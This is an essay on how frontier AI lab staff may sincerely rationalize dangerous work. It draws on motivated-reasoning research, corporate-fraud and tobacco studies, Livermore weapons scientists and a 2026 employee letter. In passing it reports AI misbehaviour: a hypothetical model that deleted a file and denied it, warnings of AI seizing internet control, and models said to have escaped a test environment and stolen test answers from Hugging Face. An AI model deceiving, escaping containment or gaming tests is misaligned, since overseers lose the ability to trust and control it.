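# How employees of frontier AI labs may come to believe sincerely that their work is acceptable

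## What does it mean to justify one's work sincerely?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their staff build large neural networks, teach them to write, program and operate computers, and sell access to the result. Their larger aim is to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

Many of the people who run these companies say that the work could end in disaster. In 2023 the heads of all three signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that listed human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their warnings have since become more specific. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that within six to twelve months an AI system might be able to direct many other AI agents and seize control of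 the whole internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs a rival lab, agreed (AFP, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). The warnings revived a debate over whether the companies are doing enough to prevent such an outcome (ABC7, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

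A month later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Ortutay counts 93 pages on risks to the business in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in a similar filing by SpaceX. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. A share filing is a poor guide to what anyone privately believes, because the law requires companies to disclose risks and lawyers have reason to list them generously, but few employers warn investors that their product might cause human extinction.

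Research on other hazardous industries suggests that people can sincerely come to believe that dangerous work is acceptable. The thousands of people who work at frontier AI labs may therefore be neither cynical nor hiding what they think, though whether this happens in the labs is an open question. If it does, four influences probably matter most: the company's mission, the shares that employees own, the belief that a rival would build the same thing, and who joins and who leaves.

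### Lying, self-deception, rationalization and error

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab finds that, in 4 of 200 test trials, a new model deleted a file and then denied it. She tells a friend that the result is a quirk of the test and that the release can go ahead. At least four things might explain her remark.

An employee who dismisses a test result suggesting that her lab's model is deceptive may be lying. She thinks the model is deceptive, but says otherwise because a delay would cost her a bonus. Or she may be deceiving herself, if she half suspects that the problem is real and keeps finding reasons not to run the follow-up test that would settle it. She may also be rationalizing, which means sincerely holding a justification because it permits what she wants or already does. In that case, she went through the test carefully, found two flaws in its design and concluded in good faith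 that the result means nothing, although she would never have looked so hard for flaws if the result had been reassuring. Finally, she may have made an honest error, if she checked the test exactly as hard as she would have checked one with a welcome result and still got it wrong.

No clear line separates self-deception from rationalization, and people presumably move between them. Rationalization is much easier to distinguish from lying, because the engineer who rationalizes believes her remark and could repeat it under oath. Calling the remark a rationalization doesn't settle whether she is mistaken, since the test may really be flawed. The word describes how someone came to hold a view, and people sometimes reach true views for bad reasons, so telling a rationalization from a good argument is a separate problem.

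### How motivated reasoning works

Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the process behind rationalization, in which people weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Researchers still start from the account that the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

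People come to believe what they want, Kunda wrote, "only to the extent that reason permits". A person who wants a certain answer first searches her memory for facts and rules of inference that support it. She accepts the answer only if she can combine them into a case that she thinks would persuade a neutral observer. Throughout, she feels objective. She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she might have built the opposite case from the rest if she had wanted to.

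In one of Kunda's own experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Kunda found no such gap among men, and even among women it appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. The men are an important comparison because they presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine and lacked only a reason to want the article to be wrong. In a later study that Kunda ran with B. R. Sherman, readers with something to lose rated the methods of a caffeine study as less sound than other readers did. They could still tell its strong parts from its weak ones, so they discounted the evidence but did not reject it entirely.

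If people need a respectable-looking case for what they want to believe, they should be most biased where the evidence leaves room to build one. Experiments that Kunda reviews tend to support this. People are readier to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits such as sensitivity, which they can define to suit themselves, and the tendency shrinks when the experimenter supplies a specific definition. Very thin evidence also leaves little room. In several experiments, people who expected to meet or date someone judged that person more likeable, but the effect did not appear in one study where they knew only the person's bland preferences about things like food and colours. Motivated reasoning is easiest when evidence is plentiful and open to several readings. The evidence on catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss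 of human control, looks much like that. There are many test results, little agreement on how to interpret them, and no past catastrophes to count.

Kunda also discusses cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct clashes with their picture of themselves as decent and sensible. In the experiments, it arose when people freely chose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences. That fairly describes joining a company that warns of extinction. People then changed their attitudes to fit what they had done, though usually only partly. In one experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it than a comparison group, but still opposed it. By analogy, an engineer who joins a lab very frightened of AI should become somewhat less frightened, but probably wouldn't stop worrying altogether.

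Kunda suspected that careful, intelligent people could be more prone to this than others. When someone wants to be right and also wants a particular answer, extra effort may just produce better justifications for that answer. Kunda said that nobody had seriously tested this idea.

Psychologists have not replaced this framework, though they have found gaps in it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) suggests that the bias is stronger when a belief is more central to a person's identity. It leaves open whether money or convenience can produce the bias when identity is not at stake, and how researchers can tell motivated reasoning from other causes of the same bias. In an old study that Kunda describes, for example, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did, but they may have thought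 smoking fairly safe before reading it. Similarly, if an engineer joined a lab because she already thought the danger small, her job did not cause that belief, even though the belief suits it.

### Danger and acceptability

When people discuss whether lab employees think their work is fine, it is easy to confuse a judgement of danger with a judgement of acceptability. The first is a belief about how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, while the second is a belief that it is right to go on with the work, given the danger.

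People can agree about how dangerous their work is and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Suppose that an engineer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. She might conclude that nobody should build such a thing, but she might also conclude that she ought to keep building it, because she thinks the chance would rise to 12 percent if her company left the field to more careless rivals. A colleague agrees about the 10 percent but resigns because he thinks the chance would fall to 8 percent if the company stopped. They disagree because they make different predictions about what would happen if the company stopped, which neither of them can observe.

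The prediction that lab staff will justify their work therefore has two forms. In the strong form, staff will come to believe the danger is small. In the weak form, they will acknowledge the danger but come to believe that continuing is right.

The strong form is easier to test. A survey finding that most lab employees rate the danger as high would be strong evidence against it. The weak form is compatible with that finding, but this is partly a weakness, because people with excellent reasons for staying and people with comfortable rationalizations would give the same answers. Supporting the weak form takes other evidence, such as signs that employees' reasons shift to fit whatever their employer has just done.

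Kunda's account gives some reason to expect the weak form at a lab whose leaders talk openly about extinction. An employee would need arguments against her own chief executive's view to believe that the danger is trivial. She needs only a view about what rivals would do otherwise to believe that the world is better off with her company in the race, and there is little data to contradict that view. The strong form is still possible, because estimates of the danger are also guesses, and colleagues may not challenge a low guess at a lab where they rarely discuss catastrophe.

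There may also be a middle route. Kunda describes an experiment in which people under different conditions gave similar percentages for how likely others in their condition were to have to take a test, but rated their own chances differently on a six-point scale. Kunda suggests that a motive can change what a number seems to mean without changing the number itself. An engineer could keep estimating a risk at 10 percent for years while slowly coming to feel that 10 percent is tolerable, and a survey that recorded only the number would miss the change.

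### What people have predicted about the labs

One argument for the strong form does not require anyone to change their mind. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical company that must either run a 10 percent risk of destroying the world or lose a fifth of its market share for certain. People's estimates of the risk vary. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough for them to accept the gamble, all its staff will sincerely, and wrongly, believe that the gamble is a good one. The post presents this as something that could happen and does not claim that it is the main factor in real labs. One reader replied with something close to the weak form, writing that staff often recognize that their company is doing something risky but still think it good, because bankruptcy would shift power to less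 responsible companies.

In a June 2025 essay, *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, Joe Rogero predicted more bluntly that anyone who joins a lab will probably either not notice that their efforts are failing or not stop when they do. He thinks the same is true of every major lab. Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, and he had always told software engineers who asked him that they should not take jobs at the labs. He argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that most safety work done inside them either helps that research along or gives the company an excuse to continue. He also argues that institutional pressure can distort what employees think as well as what they do.

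This warning is consistent with either form of the prediction, since a person can lose the ability to notice failure while still rating the danger as high. The evidence for the warning is mostly testimony and inference. Rogero cites a former OpenAI researcher's first-hand impression of the pressure and points to the safety-minded people who have left that company, but he doesn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after joining a lab. Kunda's account also applies to critics as much as to staff, and Rogero has a directional goal of his own because he works for an organization that opposes what the labs are doing.

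A more permissive answer comes from 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, and it substantially revised this guide in August 2024. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". Jobs in safety research, information security and some kinds of policy work may be among the best available for reducing the risk, partly because the labs have the strongest models and the most computing power. Most other jobs mainly speed up the technology, and the guide recommends avoiding them unless one has great trust in the company's leadership. (80,000 Hours discloses a tie of its own: a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

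80,000 Hours agrees with Rogero about the psychology more than its conclusion suggests. It warns that people who join a company thinking it takes the risks too lightly may come to take them lightly themselves, partly for social reasons. It says that most employees who describe the good their company does are being honest, but that the company has selected them for believing in its decisions. Still, it doubts that many people will reverse their views completely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat worried too. Unlike Rogero's essay, it also points out that colleagues can change a person's mind with good arguments, so a new employee whose fears subside may have learned something. The safeguards it suggests include keeping friends outside the company and staying financially able to quit.

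Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organization, gave much the same verdict in May 2026 in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Todd thought that the disagreement over lab jobs depends largely on how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely, and see little hope in safety research, favour an indefinite pause and regard lab work as useless or harmful. Those who expect humanity to get through, and want to improve the odds, are much keener on lab work. He added that it is suspiciously convenient if the most useful thing one can do turns out to be working for a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well. He advised people who take such a job anyway to write down beforehand what would make them reconsider, and to tell friends who are willing to hold them to it, because standards can slide gradually.

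## How have people in other hazardous industries come to accept their work?

Todd's worry that standards slide gradually is an old one in sociology and management research. Much of that research concerns people who were plainly breaking the law, such as teenage delinquents and employees who took part in fraud, but some concerns legal industries whose products or factories killed people. The closest match to a frontier lab is probably a nuclear weapons laboratory, because its scientists also knew that what they built could kill millions, and many were convinced that building it was right.

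### Justifying the act in advance

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that young offenders still accepted much of conventional morality, whereas a leading school of sociologists at the time thought they lived by an inverted one, in which stealing and fighting were admirable. Sykes and Matza pointed out that many delinquents felt guilt or shame when the police caught them, and that many respected honest people. Delinquents also had rules about whom they could rob, such as not stealing from friends, which they would hardly have needed if they had thought theft was fine.

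Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents accept ordinary morality but widen its exceptions. Ordinary morality allows a soldier to kill an enemy in combat but not a prisoner, and the criminal law excuses people who acted in self-defence or under compulsion. Delinquents extend excuses of this kind to cases that neither the courts nor most other people would accept. They can then regard a theft as "acceptable" even if it is not "right", and still think of themselves as decent people.

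Sykes and Matza suggested that rationalization can come before an act and make it possible, as well as soothe guilt afterwards. A boy who has already learned from his friends that robbing a crooked shopkeeper is fair punishment will struggle little with his conscience before doing it. If the same is true of AI, some engineers will have learned to justify working at a lab before they applied to one, and comparing their views before and after they joined would miss part of the effect.

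Sykes and Matza presented this as a hypothesis. They called the research in the area "scattered and fragmentary", and much of their evidence about guilt came from the impressions of people who worked with young offenders. They also set aside whether a justification was true and considered only what believing it allowed the delinquent to do. A delinquent who blames his slum neighbourhood, for example, may be right about how it affected him.

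### The rationalizations

Sykes and Matza described five techniques, and later researchers extended the list and applied it to companies. In *Business as Usual* (2004), Anand, Ashforth and Joshi wanted to explain scandals such as those at Enron and WorldCom, where many employees who knowingly cooperated in fraud were caring parents who gave to charity. They argued that employees often share rationalizations, so individuals don't have to invent their own.

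Denial of responsibility is the belief that one had no real choice. Sykes and Matza's delinquents blamed bad companions or unloving parents, and saw themselves as more acted upon than acting. In an office, the usual version is that the boss insisted. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, also lists the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. This is close to the replacement argument at AI labs, which holds that refusing the work would achieve nothing, or do harm, because someone else would do it, perhaps less carefully. A fraudster who uses the excuse claims only that he made no difference, but lab employees often go further and claim that they made things better because a rival would have been more careless.

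Denial of injury is the belief that nobody was really hurt. Delinquents described vandalism as mischief and car theft as borrowing, and said the owners could afford it. An engineer might similarly dismiss a model's deception in a test because no customer was affected, even though the test was meant to show what the model might do later.

Denial of the victim takes two forms. In one, the offender believes the victim deserved the harm, as when a pupil smashes the windows of an unfair teacher. In the other, the victim is absent, unknown or abstract, so the offender barely thinks about them. Sykes and Matza thought this second form was common in crimes against property. It seems more relevant to AI, since the people who might die in a future catastrophe are hard to picture and few engineers think they would deserve it.

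People also compare themselves with someone worse. An employee who pads her expenses thinks of the colleague who steals from customers. Similarly, people point to the faults of their critics, which Sykes and Matza called condemnation of the condemners. Delinquents said the police were corrupt and teachers had favourites. Sykes and Matza said this changes the subject, because a policeman's corruption has no bearing on whether the boy should have stolen the car.

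In an appeal to higher loyalties, a person breaks one rule to follow another that he considers more important. In Sykes and Matza's examples, a delinquent puts a small group ahead of society. He refuses to inform on a friend, for instance, although he accepts that crime is wrong, and he feels the conflict as a real dilemma. Employees of a lab with a mission to benefit humanity can claim loyalty to everyone. That may be a more powerful justification than loyalty to a gang, and it is also a better reason if the mission is genuine.

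The last common rationalization treats morality as a ledger. PA Times' *Ethical Decision-Making* describes it as a belief, possibly an unconscious one, that good acts counterbalance bad ones. But the good act may be unrelated to the harm. A lab's donation to a hospital, for example, doesn't make its next model any safer. Its safety research might, and if it does, an engineer who mentions that research is describing a reduction in the harm, not just a good act that offsets it.

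### How newcomers are drawn in

In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, Ashforth and Anand (2003) tried to explain how wrongdoing outlasts the people who started it. In their model, a practice becomes routine, employees share a story that excuses it, and newcomers learn both the practice and the excuse from their colleagues.

*Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas news article about the model, includes an example from Anand. A large American pharmacy chain found that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, was wrongly rejecting a tenth of its claims. Instead of disputing the errors, an official at the chain decided to submit every tenth claim twice. He told himself that the company was taking only what Medicare owed it and that its shareholders shouldn't have to pay for another organization's mistakes. Years later he had left, but the practice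 continued. The clerk who typed in the duplicates didn't know the reason for them and was just doing the job as her predecessors had. Because the work was split among many people, nobody could see the whole fraud.

Newcomers who do notice something wrong face friendly pressure to accept it. The veterans they get to know treat the practice as normal and encourage them to blame their misgivings on inexperience. Colleagues praise them for going along, perhaps calling them loyal or "with-it", and discourage signs of doubt. If a newcomer still resists, the group first tries to change her mind with pointed comments, and later uses insults or ostracism to make her quit. Such groups may also prefer to recruit friends, relatives and others they expect to be receptive. This hiring and quitting could leave an office as unanimous as the hypothetical company in the LessWrong post.

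Ashforth and Anand describe one way that people do change their minds, which they call incrementalism. The group first asks the newcomer to do something only slightly objectionable. She agrees because refusing would seem fussy, but she feels a little uneasy. Her colleagues offer a ready-made rationalization, and accepting it removes the unease. The next request is slightly worse, but she now compares it with what she did last month instead of with what she would have accepted before she joined. Because each step is small, she may end up far from her original standards without ever making a decision that felt important.

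This works best if she believes she chose freely, as people did in the dissonance experiments that Kunda reviewed. Someone acting under threat can tell herself she had no choice, so she doesn't need to approve of what she did. Ashforth and Anand therefore thought that open coercion was a poor way to sustain corruption and tended to produce resentment, resignations and whistle-blowers. If they are right, a pleasant workplace where people are free to object could change its employees' beliefs more than a harsh one.

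The model includes two other routes. In cooptation, rewards lead a person to resolve unclear cases in her own favour, often without her noticing. In compromise, she makes a concession to settle a conflict and finds that it commits her to more. Both could happen in a lab, where most cases are unclear and staff who care about safety must often bargain with staff who want to release a product.

Ashforth and Anand built their theoretical model from earlier research and known scandals. They did not track new employees' beliefs from year to year. The pharmacy example shows that a bad practice can survive in a company full of people who mean no harm, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens.

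### Tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silica

In *Moral Disengagement*, the psychologist Albert Bandura reaches a similar list from a different starting point, the idea that people normally keep their own conduct in check because breaking their own standards would make them think badly of themselves. He uses "moral disengagement" to describe the ways people switch off that self-criticism so that they can do harm and still live at peace with themselves.

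Bandura distinguished eight mechanisms, which *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* (2026) groups by the part of the situation each one changes. Some change how a person sees the conduct, by giving it a worthy purpose, describing it in harmless-sounding words or comparing it with something worse. Others move responsibility up to a superior or spread it across a group. A person may also play down the consequences, or see the victims as less than human or as having brought the harm on themselves. Most of these mechanisms appear in some form in Sykes and Matza, but Bandura put more emphasis on language and on how people feel less responsible when many of them each do a small part of a job. He thought the mechanisms work in whole social systems as well as in individuals, and Fida and colleagues (2024) have since developed a version of the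 theory for organizations in *The suspension of morality in organisations*.

In *Moral Disengagement in the Corporate World*, White, Bandura and Bero (2009) looked for these mechanisms in four industries that had harmed people's health: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and the industries that cause silicosis. (Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make plastic, and can cause liver cancer. Silicosis is an incurable lung disease caused by breathing in silica dust.) They read internal documents and public statements about each industry's research activities and marked the passages where a mechanism appeared. They found all but one of the mechanisms in each industry.

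The four industries made very different products, yet they relied on nearly the same arguments. But White, Bandura and Bero already regarded all four as harmful, so the result can't show how often harmless companies argue in the same way. The maker of a safe vaccine would presumably also cite a worthy purpose, compare the side effects with the disease and complain about its critics. The documents also don't reveal whether the people who wrote them were sincere, and some were probably lying.

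Better evidence of sincerity comes from British American Tobacco. In December 1996, a market research firm held 12 confidential interviews with senior staff at the company's head office. In *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues (2012) studied the interview findings alongside more than 1,700 internal documents. The staff accepted that some issues around smoking were "problematic, or delicate", but repeatedly pointed out that cigarettes were legal. One compared smoking to dressmaking because no country had banned either. They also complained that governments treated the drinks and car industries more gently, and that people now took views about tobacco for facts.

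These staff still seemed to care what others thought. Most wanted the company to do more to manage its reputation, partly because outside work they met the friends and families of smokers who had died. Fooks and colleagues think the rationalizations helped managers blame the company's loss of influence on poor communication, when the real cause was growing knowledge of what cigarettes did. The managers then built a corporate responsibility programme around the same arguments. In their strategy documents, they portrayed public health campaigners as emotional and extreme, and the company as reasonable and balanced.

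The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. The firm was there to help the company improve its communications, so staff could be expected to talk about communications. Fooks and colleagues also define neutralization very broadly. They include the company's statements that tobacco is legal and that shareholders expect profits, both of which were true. Legality was a poor answer to the question of whether selling cigarettes was right, but seeing why requires examining the argument and the facts about smoking, and calling the answer a neutralization adds nothing to the case against it.

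### The weapons scientists at Livermore

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designs nuclear weapons. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the people who worked there, and described them in his book *Nuclear Rites*. He spent two and a half years on the research, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). He had been an anti-nuclear activist who expected to die in a nuclear war, so he was unlikely to take the scientists' side.

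The scientists were more varied in religion and politics than an outsider might expect. McMaster University's summary of Gusterson's work lists atheists, Jews, Catholics, Mormons, several kinds of Protestant and three Buddhists. According to the University of California Press, which published the book, many were Christians who were deeply convinced that their work was moral, and some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. The laboratory had evidently not hired only conservatives who favored nuclear weapons, although people who thought the weapons evil presumably seldom applied.

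Some recruits had practical reasons for joining. A young weapons designer whom Gusterson calls Richard said that a physics graduate could find almost no job outside the military-industrial complex (quoted on Better Read Than Dead's *Nuclear Rites* page). This may have been a fair description of the job market, though it also sounds like a denial of responsibility.

Gusterson argues that the laboratory then changed its recruits. In passages quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, he writes that it worked on their beliefs and vocabulary and also "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". One step was getting a security clearance, which Gusterson treats as a rite of passage that turns an outsider into a member (Yee 1998, reviewing *Nuclear Rites*). Secrecy presumably also meant that a scientist with doubts could discuss the details only with people who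 had chosen the same work. The town offered little opposition, since its churches took a very different position on the laboratory from their national organizations.

Recruits learned to believe in deterrence, the theory that countries with nuclear weapons won't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. If deterrence works, a better bomb helps prevent war, and designing one can be an ethical act. Gusterson recalled in an interview with Guernica that one scientist said he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral. The scientist was comfortable working on nuclear weapons because he was convinced nobody would ever use them.

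This scientist could accept that a hydrogen bomb can destroy a city and still have a clear conscience, because he predicted that the bomb would never be used. Only the disaster he ruled out could have proved him wrong. Decades without nuclear war are what one would expect if he was right, but they might also be the result of luck. An AI engineer who believes that her company makes a catastrophe less likely relies on a similar prediction.

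Some people doubt that the weapons scientists thought this hard about ethics. Gusterson quotes Donald King, an administrator who left the laboratory and joined the anti-nuclear movement. King had the impression that most employees had come for the pay and had never thought much about the morality of the work. The writer Debra Rosenthal likewise said that scientists at two weapons laboratories in New Mexico never discussed the ethics of their work. Both were critics, but their accounts are compatible with Gusterson's. Staff can sincerely give a laboratory's official answer to the moral question when an anthropologist asks, and hardly think about it otherwise.

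Gusterson's own view of weapons work changed too. The scientist who first impressed him was his opponent in a debate at a local high school, three years before he moved to Livermore. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that by 1996 he was describing weapons work as "important and honorable". He may have gone through the process he was studying, in which likeable colleagues gradually make a frightening job seem normal, or he may just have met people with better arguments than he expected. As with the scientists themselves, we can't tell which from the change of mind alone.

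### What may not carry over to AI

Tobacco companies had understood since at least the 1950s that smoking causes cancer, but they denied it in public, and their employees could simply repeat the denial. Frontier AI labs openly acknowledge that their technology could cause human extinction, and in this respect they are much more like the Livermore weapons laboratory than British American Tobacco. This openness might even help an employee justify her work, if she comes to feel that a danger her bosses discuss so frankly must be in responsible hands.

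The harm from AI also lies mostly in the future. Tobacco executives could read the death statistics, but no one can count the victims of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. Sykes and Matza would expect this to make the harm easier to ignore. But there may turn out to be nothing to rationalize. Researchers can say which of the tobacco industry's arguments were bad because they know what happened, which nobody can yet do for the AI labs. The labs' work is also legal and widely admired, unlike the fraud that Ashforth and Anand wrote about.

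Another difference is that AI staff would be among the victims. Unlike a fraudster, who hurts other people, an engineer who helps to cause human extinction dies too, and so do her children. This gives her a strong reason to judge the risk correctly. It may not fully protect her from error, since the women who doubted the caffeine warning in Kunda's experiment were the ones it concerned most. The engineer may have even less to gain than they did from facing bad news. A coffee drinker who believes the warning can stop drinking coffee and be safer, while an engineer who resigns loses her salary and still faces almost exactly the same risk.

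Leaving is probably also easier for AI lab staff. Richard saw almost no civilian jobs for physicists, but an experienced AI engineer can usually find other work, even if it pays less. So staff who stay at a lab are more likely to be there by choice. By Ashforth and Anand's reasoning, having chosen to stay should make them more inclined to believe in the work, and more of those who don't believe in it should also have left.

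### Patterns to look for in the labs

Any of these justifications might be true when an AI engineer offers it, so hearing one at a lab proves little. It is more informative to look at who offers which justification, and when. If the findings from other industries carry over, several patterns should appear:

- Most staff admit that the danger is serious and defend the work by its purpose, as the Livermore scientists did. Widespread denial of the danger would fit the tobacco industry better.
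- Staff compare their company with more careless rivals much more often than they compare building the technology with not building it.
- They place the responsibility for stopping with executives, governments or the competition between companies, and seldom with themselves.
- They count good works in the company's favour even when those works do nothing to reduce the risk.
- They answer critics by calling them naive or extreme, including critics who have made a specific argument.
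- The same people worry less the longer they stay, especially if they have a lot of money at stake, as many bankers did before 2008. A fall in the average level of worry would not be enough, because worried people may simply have left.
- The level of risk that staff accept rises in small steps, each of which looks reasonable beside the last. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described something similar at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.
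- When the company reverses a policy, its employees find new reasons for thinking that the company is right. If many of them instead object, or say that the old policy was better, that would count against the prediction.

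## Do AI lab employees believe their work is safe?

If AI staff are like the Livermore weapons scientists, most will admit that their work is dangerous and defend it anyway. The strong form of the prediction is that they will think the danger is small. The best evidence comes from an open letter that lab employees published in July 2026 and a survey that Anthropic ran of its own staff a few weeks later. Neither settles the question, partly because most employees didn't sign the letter and the survey was about something else.

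### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people, nearly all of them employees of frontier labs, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

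The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that those he talked to want to be able to slow down later if they have to, but don't want a pause.

An employee who thought the danger was still distant could therefore sign. Mowshowitz, who would have liked stronger wording, thinks this vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because staff could support the request without accepting any particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could refer either to today's models breaking out of test environments or to future AI replacing humanity. A signature shows that someone takes loss of control seriously enough to want preparations, but we can't infer from it how likely they think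 disaster is.

Signing also carried little risk at some labs. Dario Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In 2024, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter about the dangers of AI, and six of them stayed anonymous. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, The Hill reported. Staff may well have become more worried between the two letters, but agreeing with an employer is also much safer than criticizing it.

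The letter's timing probably also led more people to sign it. Shortly before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### How many staff signed?

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Of these 1,134 entries, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

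Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for three company names on the evening of 28 July and compared the results with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

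The Anthropic headcount looks about right, since Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) puts it at more than 5,000 in November. The Google share is probably too high, because Mowshowitz takes the 10,219 to be the staff of Google DeepMind alone, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security executive in its cloud business. Later signatures don't change the figures much. Even if all 190 people who signed between the first day's count and 2 August had worked at Anthropic, its share would have been only about 13 percent.

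Around nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign the letter, and the proportion was higher at OpenAI and Google. These people don't necessarily all think their work is safe. Some may not have heard about the letter in time, and Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior staff. The headcounts also include salespeople and recruiters. Some of them signed, but many may feel that AI policy is not their subject. Others may be frightened of AI but distrust governments even more, or think the letter was too weak to be worth signing. Fear of the employer is a less likely explanation, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies supported the letter and staff could sign anonymously.

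Still, lab employees sign letters in large numbers when they care enough. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Altman, whom it had just fired. That crisis threatened to break up the company within days, so it isn't a fair comparison with a request for new policy tools. But the gap between 90 percent and 3 percent makes it hard to believe that nearly everyone at OpenAI is alarmed about losing control of AI and merely neglected to sign.

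### What the signatories said about the danger

Seventy signatories left public comments on the first day, and they disagreed about how great the risk from AI was. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, said that building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it was "insane and suicidal". Jeremy Hadfield, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, did not think the current pace of development was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected a good outcome but thought the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. An anonymous Google employee wanted to spend more time understanding AI "even if the risk is very low".

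Some of the worried signatories do the work that makes AI more capable. David Clyde works on pretraining at OpenAI, the early stage of training in which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data. He said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said more mildly that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. If people convince themselves their own work is harmless, pretraining staff should be among the least worried. Clyde and Joseph are counterexamples, but they volunteered their views, and we don't know what most of their colleagues think.

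Many commenters blamed competition between companies or countries, and looked to governments for a solution. Research on other industries would predict this, but the letter was a request to a government about competition, so its signers would be likely to write about both anyway. A few discussed their own employer's part. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, worried that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

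Some people doubted that the signatories were sincere. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. These suspicions are reasonable when applied to a chief executive, who can change what a company does and profits from weaker competition, but less convincing when applied to a software engineer who signed anonymously.

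Some staff have gone much further than the letter. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic safety team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The other signatories may or may not agree with this number.

### What did Anthropic ask its staff?

A survey can include people who would never sign a public letter, so it should give a better picture of what ordinary employees think. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared what Anthropic staff and US adults expect from AI. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the method. Between 9 and 12 August, 1,334 employees from all departments, about a quarter of the company by the LinkedIn count, answered an internal poll. Morning Consult, a polling firm, put most of the same questions to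 10,980 US adults and weighted their answers to match the population. The staff answers were unweighted, so the results may overrepresent employees who like talking about the future of AI.

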